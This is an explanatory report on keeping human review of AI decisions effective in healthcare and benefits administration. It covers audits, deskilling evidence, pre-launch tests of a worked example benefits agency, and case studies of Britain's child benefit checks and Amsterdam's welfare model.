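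*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital does not offer ECMO to anyone below 10%, so the patient goes without it and dies, as do similar patients. After retraining on records from 2020 to 2025, the model puts the chance of survival at 0%. If ECMO has improved in the meantime, the hospital will not find out, because it no longer tries ECMO on these patients.

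The original prediction could even have been right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a prediction can prevent learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. Some of these patients might have died even with ECMO, but a hospital that never offers it cannot learn which ones.

Retraining can also undo the benefit of a model that works. Suppose a model flags 100 patients at risk of dangerously low blood pressure, and 50 of them would develop it without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 40 of the 50 cases. The records now show low blood pressure in only 10% of flagged patients, so a model retrained on those records may stop flagging similar patients. If doctors then stop treating such patients early, 40 more in every 100 would develop low blood pressure.

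*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients who received treatment despite a poor prediction. This works only if doctors sometimes disregard the model, and the patients they treat anyway may be healthier than their scores suggest. Balcarcel and colleagues discuss the more reliable method of randomly choosing which hospitals or teams use the model and comparing how their patients do. Such trials are expensive and can take years, and the model may be out of date by the time they finish.

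### Override logs and random audits

Override logs are cheaper and available immediately, but a low override rate can mean either that the model is good or that reviewers are not paying attention. If staff at each of two offices review 10,000 outputs and override 90, all of them correctly, both offices have an override rate of 0.9%. But if the model made 100 errors in the first office and 1,000 in the second, ten errors remain in the first and 910 in the second.

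Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) note in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that edits to AI-written drafts are also ambiguous. A clinician who changes little may have received a good draft or may have barely read it.

An auditor can tell the two offices apart only by checking outputs that staff accepted. In a random sample of 200 accepted outputs, the auditor would probably find no errors in the first office and about 18 in the second. From those 18 errors, the auditor could estimate that roughly 5% to 13% of the second office's accepted outputs were wrong. Similarly, a random sample of 200 of the benefit decisions described above would contain about 20 errors, revealing the 10% error rate that did not show up in appeals.

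Small audits are much less useful for rare errors. Finding no errors in 200 files is still consistent with an error rate of about 1.5%, or 150 wrong decisions in 10,000. An agency worried about a rare but severe error, such as wrongly stopping someone's only income, should take an additional sample from the cases where that error could happen.

Auditors should also decide each case before seeing what the model and the reviewer concluded, or they may adopt the same mistake. Auditors will also make their own mistakes. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI and staff separately extracted quality measures from hospital records. When the two disagreed, the staff were wrong nearly half the time. An audit that blamed the AI for every disagreement would have reported almost twice as many AI errors as there were.

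Organizations can learn more from their logs by looking at when overrides happen. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking how acceptance rates change as reviewers get tired. If staff override 4% of outputs in the morning and 1% of similar cases in the late afternoon, fatigue is a more likely explanation than an improvement in the model.

When an audit finds that reviewers missed many errors, the organization still has to work out whether they have stopped trying or can no longer do the task. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, suggests testing them under standard conditions in which they are motivated to do well. Reviewers who perform well may need more time or a better reason to check, while those who perform badly may need practice or retraining.

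### Do reviewers lose skill when they work with AI?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A common quality measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced polyp-detection AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days and not on others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors were all experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

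This could mean the doctors had come to rely on the AI, but other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The patients in the later examinations without AI were slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. It was largest at the centers with the highest initial rates, which would be expected if those rates were high partly by chance.

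The examinations done with AI are a further reason for caution, because their detection rate of 25.3% was also below the 28.4% that doctors had achieved before AI was introduced. If the doctors had lost skill only when working unaided, detection with AI should have been at least as high as before. Either the doctors had become less careful even with AI, or something else, such as a different mix of patients, lowered detection both with and without it.

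In either case, a center that looked only at the later period would have missed the decline. Doctors in that period found adenomas more often with AI (25.3%) than without it (22.4%), so the center might have credited the AI with an improvement, even though both rates were lower than in the earlier period.

A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but after adjustment there was almost no change.

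Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear once the AI is gone, which would fit a change in attention better than a lasting loss of skill. The Norwegian results make a lasting decline as large as the Polish one seem unlikely among experienced doctors, but a smaller one is still possible. Some inexperienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase, and the experience that all the inexperienced doctors gained during the trial could have hidden a loss of skill.

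*Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that medical AI erodes skills and found only the Polish study. Budzyń and two coauthors call their study hypothesis-generating and want rigorous trials to follow.

### Keeping skills that people rarely use

Even if skill loss is small in colonoscopy, an organization may have good financial reasons to let its reviewers' skills fade. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) model an organization that uses an automated checker alongside human reviewers and bears the full cost of missed errors. Practice keeps the reviewers skilled but takes time away from other work. As the checker improves, human skill adds less while the checker is running, so the organization pays for less practice.

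In one simulation, an organization with a weak checker catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With a strong checker, those figures are 99.3% and 21.5%. The organization starts retraining immediately, and after ten periods the gap between the two cases has shrunk to six percentage points. The strong checker still lowers total expected cost, so letting skills fade can be reasonable if failures are rare and work can safely stop. It would be a poor choice for a hospital that has to keep treating patients during an outage.

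Retraining after a failure may come too late. If skill fades by 10% per period and retraining takes four periods to help, reviewers need to start with about 37% more skill than the minimum to stay above it until then. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) shows how people can gradually lose this margin. In their model, people delegate more whenever AI outperforms them, which leaves them less practice and makes AI look even better by comparison.

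Heydari models how to assign scarce reviewers when reviewing also develops their skill. A case passes through three stages and succeeds only if all three are right, but staff can review just one stage of one case per period. Each review may make the specialist who does it better at correcting errors, and a successful correction may improve the AI. Under a simple rule, the review goes to the stage with the least accurate AI, and ties go to the specialist who corrects errors best. After subtracting the cost of review, this rule produced about 11% more successful work than choosing stages at random.

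This is a useful argument for treating review as training, but it does not show how to keep skills from fading, because skills never fade in Heydari's model. The rule even stops review once every AI reaches its best level, at which it still makes errors 10% of the time. If skills do fade without practice, reviewers would then gradually lose the ability to catch those errors.

Some industries require practice even when it has no short-term benefit. Gan and Gan note that US reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status, and that US airline pilots need three takeoffs and landings every 90 days. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that medicine adopt scheduled practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. The separate audits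 seem especially worthwhile because they would also show a hospital whether it has a skill problem.

### What has shortened correction

In several of the cases described earlier, errors ended only after someone examined the method rather than individual complaints. Robodebt ended about two months after the Solicitor-General's legal advice, and New Zealand's ministry restored the winter payments after its senior leaders learned the full extent of the problem. Michigan's agency reopened cases without waiting for people to ask, which helped tens of thousands who had never appealed.

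Penda Health began to correct its problem much sooner, after about a month. It compared clinicians who could see the alerts with those who could not and found that displaying the alerts was making little difference, so it began coaching clinicians without having to wait for patients to complain.

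## Which tests before launch could reveal a workflow failure?

An organization could find many of these failures before launch, but no single test covers the whole workflow. A model that is accurate on live cases can still overwhelm the people who review its outputs. Even if reviewers catch most errors, the few they miss can take a year to repair.

An invented example shows how the tests can be used together. A state agency handles 10,000 food-benefit renewals a month. It wants a language model to compare the income entered in each file with the household's pay stubs and flag households whose benefit looks too high. A reviewer confirms or dismisses each flag. If the reviewer confirms it, a caseworker lowers the benefit and the household gets a letter. The vendor expects about 1,000 flags a month, 80% of them correct. Twenty experienced caseworkers have 50 hours a week in total to review flags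 and repair mistakes. Their time costs $40 an hour including employee benefits, the rate Chohlas-Wood assumes for similar reviews.

### Asking what happens if an output is wrong, late or missing

In a *hazard analysis*, the agency's team lists every step between the model's output and its effect on a person, including letters, deadlines and transfers between computer systems. For each step, the team records in a table what would happen if the output were wrong, late or missing, who would be harmed and what would stop the harm. Reviewers and caseworkers should take part because they know how the work differs from the official procedure.

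| Step | Wrong | Late | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checks the file | It flags a correct file | The flag arrives after the agency has paid | The file shows "no discrepancy" although nothing checked it |
| Reviewer checks the flag | The reviewer confirms a false flag | After five working days, the software treats the flag as confirmed | Same as late |
| Household gets a letter | The letter gives the wrong figure | It arrives after the deadline to object | It goes to an old address, and the lower benefit stands |
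| Caseworker repairs a mistake | The household gets the wrong amount | The household goes short for another month | The benefit resumes, but nobody pays the shortfall |

The most dangerous entry is the five-day rule, which the vendor included to keep the queue short. If reviewers fell behind, the software would cut benefits without anyone looking at the files. The agency changes the default so that an unreviewed flag leaves the benefit unchanged. It also has the software show "not checked" when the model has not run.

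A hazard analysis includes only the failures a team thinks of, and it cannot show how often they will happen. It is still a good first test because it takes few resources and shows what later tests should measure.

### Running the model without showing its outputs

In a *silent trial*, or shadow mode, the model runs on live cases while staff decide them as usual without seeing its outputs. Evaluators then compare the outputs with the correct answers. Because nobody acts on the predictions, a silent trial avoids the problem with the radiotherapy and ECMO models, whose predictions could change the outcomes used to judge them.

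Past accuracy may not carry over to live cases. In *The silent trial*, a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants fell from an AUC of 0.90 on past cases to 0.50 on live ones, no better than chance, partly because the infants' ages and the image format had changed. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) points out that comparing the two groups of patients beforehand could have saved time. An organization can make this comparison with records it already has.

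A silent trial can also help an organization decide how to set up the software. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester. The software looks for 124 kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays, and the trusts had to choose which ones should move an X-ray up the queue. They ran it silently for two months on 13,802 X-rays from family doctors' patients, and also ran it on older X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer.

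| Abnormalities that trigger priority | Share of known cancers prioritized | Share of all X-rays prioritized |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

Using 41 abnormalities instead of 18 would have prioritized about 3,700 more X-rays over the two months and sped up the reading of an estimated nine more cancers. A group of clinicians chose 32. The spreadsheet the team used for these comparisons is free for research and use in Britain's National Health Service.

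The design saved a lot of work but limits what the trial can show. Nobody checked which of the 13,802 patients had cancer, so Bramley and colleagues assumed 1% did. The older X-rays included only cancers that a radiologist had reported as abnormal at the time, so the trial provides little evidence about the cancers radiologists overlook.

Silent trials vary widely in what they measure and report. Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) reviewed silent trials in healthcare from around the world. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), some trials used measures that were not clinically useful, while others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, add that the review found inconsistent terms and reporting, and no formal guidance. A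 hospital that hears a product "passed a silent trial" should therefore ask what the trial measured. The CANAIRI project is now writing guidance, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to be mandatory.

Even a well-run silent trial can't show how people will respond to the outputs, including through automation bias or alert fatigue, because nobody sees an alert. Accuracy is also a poor guide to how much work staff will have to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

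Before a silent trial starts, a hospital should also decide which outputs are serious enough for someone to tell the clinician. In Penda Health's study, the software raised red alerts for one of the patients who died, but the clinician could not see them.

The benefits agency runs the model silently for a month and gets 1,500 flags, only 60% of them correct. Many of the false flags come from pay stubs that households photographed with a phone, because the upload software cropped the edges. The agency fixes the software and repeats the trial, which produces 1,200 flags. Auditors check a random 200 of them and find that 150 (75%) are correct. They also check 200 files without flags and find that 10 contain an error the model should have found.

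These samples imply about 900 correct flags, 300 false ones and 440 missed errors a month, so the model finds roughly two-thirds of the errors. The agency had planned to stop its other income checks at launch but now decides to keep them.

### Deciding which outputs can skip review

Some organizations use a second model, or *verifier*, to score the first model's answers, and send people only the answers with low scores. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) describes a method for choosing the score above which an answer can skip review.

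In their setup, the first model revises its answer until the verifier's score reaches a threshold or it runs out of attempts. Before launch, the organization tries several combinations of threshold and attempt limit on pilot tasks, and experts judge the answers that would have skipped review. Suppose the organization will tolerate an error rate of α among these answers, and the experts find B errors in the R answers they check for one combination. The method calculates

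P(Binomial(R, α) ≤ B),

the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly α. It approves the combination if this chance is small enough. When it tests more combinations, it requires stronger evidence for each, because a bad one has more chances to pass by luck. From the approved combinations, it picks the one that lets the most answers skip review. If none passes, people handle every task.

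With one threshold and one attempt, the experts can show with 90% confidence that the error rate is below 5% by checking 45 answers, if all of them are right, since 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.10. If they find one error, they need to check 77 answers in total, and if they find two, they need 105.

Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports, with the same 5% limit and 90% confidence but 30 possible combinations. With 1,000 evaluations, it approved a combination in only 3 of 30 runs. With 5,000, it approved one in 29 of 30 runs, and on average about 24% of new questions skipped review, with an error rate of 1.2%. They also tried trusting the verifier without expert evaluations, letting an answer skip review after three or five consecutive scores of at least 0.90 or 0.95. Between 77% and 87% of answers then skipped review, but 5.7% to 8.2% of those were wrong.

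The number of evaluations needed depends heavily on how far the true error rate is below the limit. In simulations with a 10% limit, an organization needed 600 evaluations when the true error rate was 5% and 16,300 when it was 9%.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- The pilot tasks are independent of each other and resemble the live ones.
- Neither model changes after the test.
- The experts' judgments are correct.

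A new pay-stub format could break the first assumption, and a vendor's update would break the second. The financial test also avoided some of the difficulty of the third. Its correct answers came from a public benchmark. The researchers corrected the benchmark with AI help and dropped 377 questions whose answers they could not settle. The limit applies to the average, so a model could meet it while getting a third of the cases from one small employer wrong.

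The benefits agency hopes that its clearest flags can skip human review. Before the second silent trial, it chooses one score threshold for skipping review and a 5% limit on the share of flags above it that are wrong. Of the 200 flags its auditors checked, 105 scored above the threshold, and five of those (4.8%) were wrong. This is weak evidence that the true rate is below the limit, because if the rate were exactly 5%, a sample of 105 would contain five or fewer errors 57% of the time. The agency needed two errors or fewer, so it decides to have people review every flag.

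### Planting known errors

A *seeded-error exercise* measures both the catch rate and the wrongful override rate. The organization plants wrong outputs among correct ones, gives them all to reviewers in realistic conditions, and counts how many wrong outputs they correct and how many correct ones they override.

To estimate a catch rate near p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, an organization needs about

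n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

planted errors. For a rate near 70% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.01, or about 81.

This assumes the 81 results are independent. They aren't if a few reviewers see many errors each, because one careless reviewer can then affect a large share of the results. If each reviewer sees m errors, n planted errors give only as much information as n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. ρ measures how much reviewers differ, from 0 if they are all equally good to 1 if each catches either everything or nothing. The table assumes ρ is 0.1.

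| Reviewers | Planted errors each | Total planted errors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 40 | 3 | 120 |
| 20 | 7 | 140 |
| 10 | 39 | 390 |

With eight reviewers or fewer, no number of planted errors would be enough to show how well reviewers in general would do, including people the organization has not hired yet. If the organization tests its whole team and wants to know only about that team, about 81 errors are enough.

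The conditions of a planted-error exercise can matter as much as its size. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal work of a US hospital over nine months. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed only 12%. The radiologists knew the laboratory session was a test, so the rarity of cancer in normal work may not explain the whole gap. A hospital that relied on the laboratory session would still have overestimated how many cancers its radiologists catch. A planted-error exercise should therefore include wrong outputs about as often as the silent trial found them.

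Tests should also give reviewers the same amount of time they will have after launch. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer drafts with planted mistakes and varied how many facts the reviewer could look up. The reviewer caught 32% of the mistakes with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People may not follow the same pattern, but a catch rate means little unless the organization also reports how long reviewers had.

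Planting errors in live work gives the most realistic results, but a planted case could cause harm if someone treated it as real. Evans and colleagues gave each planted mammogram a fictitious name and identity number and blocked it from official reports. The software identified a case as planted as soon as a radiologist tried to report it as abnormal. All the radiologists had agreed to take part, and none reported recognizing a planted case.

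A benefits agency could take similar precautions. It should plant invented households and never change a real family's file. It should block planted cases from the payment and mailing systems and have someone check every day that none has reached them. Planted cases take time away from real ones, so the agency should stop adding them when the queue is long. If it can't guarantee these protections, it should run the exercise in a copy of the software and accept that reviewers will know it is a test.

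ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option for checking that reviewers' input is meaningful. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws in the work of AI agents, and compares this to testing samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples. Planted cases may be more useful for measuring review than for improving it. In laboratory experiments on tumor detection, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) found no convincing evidence that planted cases made people better at telling tumors from normal tissue than a standard double check did.

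The benefits agency runs the test on a copy of its software, using closed cases that state auditors have already checked. Each of its 20 reviewers gets 21 correct flags and seven wrong ones, the same proportion as in the silent trial. They do one session at the planned five minutes per flag and another, with different files, at 12 minutes. Half do the longer session first, so that practice doesn't favor either.

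| Time per flag | Wrong flags caught | Correct flags dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 77 of 140 (55%) | 34 of 420 (8%) |
| 12 minutes | 112 of 140 (80%) | 17 of 420 (4%) |

Reviewers given five minutes would let through almost half of the wrong flags. The agency decides to allow 12 minutes, but first it has to check whether it has enough staff.

### Finding where the queue starts to grow

A *capacity simulation* shows how a workflow would perform with different volumes, review times and amounts of rework. A spreadsheet is often enough to find the point at which work arrives faster than staff can finish it. The queueing formula given earlier also accounts for the effect of a few very long cases.

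A simulation can mislead if it leaves out work that the queue creates. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) models the phone lines on which people in Missouri had to complete an interview to get food benefits. The case was a staffing failure and did not involve a learned model. In 2023, about half of all denials were for missing the interview, not for being ineligible, and some applicants had called ten or twenty times without getting through. The standard formula for staffing call centers assumes that people who hang up never call again, so it recommends too few staff.

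Suppose 100 new people call every hour and staff can answer 80 calls. If nobody calls back after hanging up, 20 of the 100 calls go unanswered. If 90% of those who hang up call back, the line eventually receives 280 calls an hour, and 200 go unanswered. Staff still help 80 people an hour, but the share of calls they answer drops from 80% to 29%. Missouri's data did not record repeat calls, so Daw and colleagues inferred the pattern from court documents and daily call volumes. An agency planning a new system could record repeat calls from the start.

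In a four-week month, the benefits agency gets 300 flags a week, 75 of them wrong. It assumes that 60% of households with a wrongly reduced benefit will contact it, and that each mistake takes three hours to fix. The agency compares reviewing every flag with reviewing only the half with the largest discrepancies. In the silent trial, that half had about the same share of wrong flags as the rest.

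| Flags reviewed per week | Time per flag | Review hours | Repair hours | Total hours | Wrong cuts per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 minutes | 25 | 61 | 86 | 34 |
| 300 | 12 minutes | 60 | 27 | 87 | 15 |
| 150 | 5 minutes | 13 | 30 | 43 | 17 |
| 150 | 12 minutes | 30 | 14 | 44 | 8 |

Careful review adds almost no staff time overall here, because it saves nearly as much time on repairs. But staff have only 50 hours, so the agency can't review every flag at either speed. It decides to launch with 150 flags a week and 12 minutes to review each one.

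The agency then varies the assumptions. If 20% more flags arrive than usual, the work takes about 52 hours and a small backlog builds up. If each repair takes five hours instead of three, the work takes more than 50 hours even in a normal week, and the backlog never clears.

A simulation that counts only staff hours can also make an agency that is hard to reach look more efficient, because fewer complaints mean less work. If only 20% of affected households complained, five-minute review of 150 flags would take about 23 hours a week, compared with 35 for careful review. The five-minute review would look better even though it wrongly cuts twice as many benefits. The agency therefore compares wrong cuts as well as hours.

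### Following one wrong decision until it is repaired

In an *end-to-end rehearsal*, the organization deliberately makes a wrong decision about a test case and follows it through notice, appeal and repair. Someone who didn't design the system plays the affected person, using only the letter, phone number and website that a real person would have. The organization records what this person understood, how long each step took and whether the repair restored everything the person had lost.

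One easy test is to call the phone line. Daw and colleagues report that Senator Elizabeth Warren's office called the US Social Security Administration every hour and found waits of 100 minutes, with only half of the calls reaching a person. They also note a weakness in the test calls that the US tax agency once used, which asked artificial questions rather than ones real callers had asked.

The benefits agency creates ten test households with wrongly reduced benefits and recruits ten people who have received food benefits to play them. Only three can tell from the letter which pay stub the agency is questioning. All ten eventually win their appeals, but the software restores the benefit from the following month and never pays the shortfall from earlier months. Nobody had noticed because the team that restores benefits and the team that pays arrears each assumed the other would handle the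 shortfall.

The agency postpones the launch by a month. It rewrites the letter to show both income figures and the pay stub they came from. It also adds an automatic back payment and decides to keep paying the old amount while a household disputes a cut.

A rehearsal shows whether people can get an error corrected, but not how many will. These ten volunteers had agreed to take part and opened their letters, but a household that has moved, doesn't read English or is afraid of the agency may never start an appeal.

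### Starting with a few real cases

In a *staged launch*, an organization uses the model on a small share of real cases and expands its use only if the results are good. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) proposes a similar progression for medical AI, based on the phases of drug trials.

Even a small launch can show which steps fail in practice. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes a program that used AI to identify women at high risk of breast cancer so that a radiologist could read their mammograms immediately. Of the first 100 women, six did not get an immediate reading, four because staff were too busy and two because of the wait. Another 31 needed more imaging. Five of them could not have it the same day, and one of those five never came back. These delays came from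 appointments and staffing, so a silent trial could not have revealed them.

The organization should decide in advance which test results would make it stop. Otherwise, people who have spent a year on the project will be tempted to explain away bad results. The ICO guidance calls for a written test plan with target accuracy rates and acceptable tolerances. It also suggests a fallback, such as returning to manual work, in case reviewers find a serious problem.

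Based on its earlier tests, the benefits agency expects about 6.5% of cuts to be wrong. Auditors will check the first 100 cuts before any payment changes, and the agency will pause if 12 or more are wrong. This gives about a 3% chance of pausing unnecessarily if the true error rate is 6.5%, and an 84% chance of pausing if it is 15%. The agency will also pause if the workflow would wrongly end any household's benefit, because waiting for a pattern would be too dangerous.

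The auditors find 14 wrong cuts, and the agency pauses the launch. The software's records show that reviewers spent an average of seven minutes per flag, not 12, because their supervisors were still ranking them by how many files they cleared. The seeded-error exercise didn't reveal this because nobody ranked the reviewers during it. The agency drops the ranking and starts again. Auditors find seven wrong cuts in the next 100, and the launch continues.

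A staged launch shows whether things are going badly, but not whether they would have gone better without the model. For that, the agency would have to choose at random which renewals go through the new workflow. It expects the workflow to reduce the share of renewals with this type of payment error from about 13% to 9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, it would need to audit about

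7.85 × [0.13 × 0.87 + 0.09 × 0.91] / 0.04² ≈ 960

renewals in each group. If the same staff handled both groups, they might also apply what they learned from the flags to the other files, which would hide some of the benefit. Randomizing by office would avoid this but would require more cases, for the same reason that a seeded-error exercise with few reviewers needs more errors.

Chohlas-Wood recommends that evaluations of such systems in practice also measure processing times, how many documents applicants must provide, and whether eligible people get the correct benefit. A workflow could reduce payment errors while making the program so hard to use that people give up.

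### What the tests cost

The table gives staff costs for the invented agency, assuming an audit takes 30 minutes per file. It leaves out the technical work of connecting the model to the agency's systems, which could cost more than all the tests. The last column suggests alternatives for an organization with only a few reviewers.

| Test | Staff cost | Smaller version |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | $2,000 | Three people for an afternoon |
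| Silent trial, run twice | $16,000 | Audit 50 files, or share a trial with similar organizations |
| Threshold calibration | Nothing extra, because it reuses the silent trial's audits | Review every output |
| Seeded-error exercise | $9,000 | Plant 20 errors |
| Capacity simulation | $600 | The same spreadsheet |
| End-to-end rehearsal | $2,400 | One or two test cases |
| Staged launch with 200 audited cuts | $4,000 | Audit the first 30 decisions |
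| Randomized comparison | $38,000 | Usually not affordable |

The hazard analysis, capacity simulation and rehearsal suit a small organization best. They take about the same amount of work however few cases the organization handles, and in the example they revealed a dangerous default, an impossible workload and a missing back payment without requiring a large sample.

Small samples can still reveal a serious failure. If reviewers catch 5 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate is very probably below 50%, and the organization should not rely on them. But if they catch 14, the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. Similarly, finding no mistakes in the first 30 decisions is consistent with an error rate of almost 10%.

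*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares checklists with experiments that measure whether overseers detect bad outputs, and warns that the experiments take substantial skill in user research. An organization that can afford the experiments may still lack that skill and be tempted to settle for a checklist, which can confirm that a reviewer exists but not that the reviewer detects bad outputs.

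Testing is harder still for AI agents that carry out many steps on their own, because nobody can list every sequence of actions they might take. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that reliable coverage before launch is too expensive for most organizations, so people also have to supervise agents while they work. An organization can greatly reduce the number of failures it has to test for by limiting what an agent may do without approval, for example by letting it draft letters but not change payments.

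## Have tests before launch predicted what happened?

The benefits agency found its faults in time, but it is an invented example, so it can't show how well such tests work in practice. Britain's tax authority, the city of Amsterdam and Google each tested a real system and still ran into serious problems once it was used on real cases.

### Britain's child benefit checks

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. It may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday, so it can keep paying people who have moved abroad. To find them, it had the Home Office, the interior ministry, compare claimants with airline passenger records. The system matched data without using a learned model, and HMRC says its staff decided whether to suspend payments.

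Travel records are weak evidence of where someone lives. They include people who booked a flight and never took it, and these records missed the return of people who flew out and came home by ferry. HMRC knew about such problems. In its 2024 pilot, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), experienced staff first checked payroll tax records for signs that each person was still working in Britain, and removed 527 of 4,183 matches. HMRC then suspended payments to the other 3,656 claimants, asked them to prove that they lived in Britain, and concluded that 61% were ineligible.

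When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it stopped checking payroll records before suspending payments. The minister Dan Tomlinson confirmed this in a written answer to Parliament in January 2026, saying HMRC had wanted to "streamline the process" and planned to consider employment later in each enquiry (Parallel Parliament, *Child Benefit*, 2026). The National Audit Office reports that staffing was a key reason. The experienced staff HMRC had planned to use were not available in time, and HMRC considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them.

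HMRC also lengthened the letter it sent to people who had traveled to most European countries, from six pages to 14, with more than 70 questions. In a third, accidental change, the Home Office searched five years of travel records instead of one, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

By late October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. By April 2026, it had confirmed that 8,829 of them were eligible and had cleared another 5,327 through a belated payroll check. These 14,156 families are 59% of those who lost payments. Other published counts range from about 13,700, in The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, to about 17,000, in Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. The audit office's figure of 14,156 is the best available because it covers every case. It may include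 some people who were not eligible, because HMRC had begun letting claimants confirm their eligibility by phone without documents and the belated payroll check was less thorough than the original.

### The warning in the pilot's results

Dropping the payroll check explains only part of the harm. If HMRC had made the check first, about 5,300 families would have kept their payments, but the other 8,829 would still have lost theirs while they gathered evidence.

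The pilot had already shown that eligible families would lose payments. HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 claimants in 2024, and 1,411 of them (39%) turned out to be eligible. At that rate, suspending payments to 23,794 claimants would cut off about 9,200 eligible families, even with the payroll check in place.

HMRC saw the same results as a success because it looked at how many ineligible claims it found. The pilot found fraud or error in 61% of cases, compared with 50% in HMRC's other child benefit checks, and HMRC predicted savings of about £14 for every £1 spent. It expected eligible claimants to face only a "small additional administrational burden". Even after the rollout, it could not say how long, on average, eligible families had gone without payments.

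The rollout began slowly, which gave HMRC another chance to catch the problem by checking early cases before it opened many more. It opened about 2,000 enquiries from the start of August to mid-September. If those cases resembled the later ones, a payroll check on a random 100 of them would have cleared about 22 people. But HMRC was tracking ineligible claims, savings and phone calls, and claimants had a month to reply. Calls rose sharply only in October, after HMRC had begun opening thousands of enquiries a week. HMRC recognized the problem around the middle of that month, but it still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, its busiest week.

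HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 and now gives claimants a month to reply before it suspends payments. It also restored the payroll check. At first it opened only 50 enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff had handled every case.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam, by contrast, tested its welfare model directly for discrimination, the harm it feared most after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The learned model, called Smart Check, used 15 pieces of information to decide which welfare applications investigators should examine. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit applicants' homes, so being wrongly flagged could distress applicants even if they eventually got the benefit.

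For its first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, so this was close to a silent trial. The city's main measure was the share of all people in a group who were wrongly flagged, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

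That choice affected which group appeared to be treated worse. In one set of results for the original model, 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33% for non-Dutch applicants, so by that measure the model treated Dutch people worse. But it flagged non-Dutch people much more often. As a result, 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged, compared with 13.7% of Dutch ones. The city considered this second measure fairer because it reflects who bears the burden of needless investigations.

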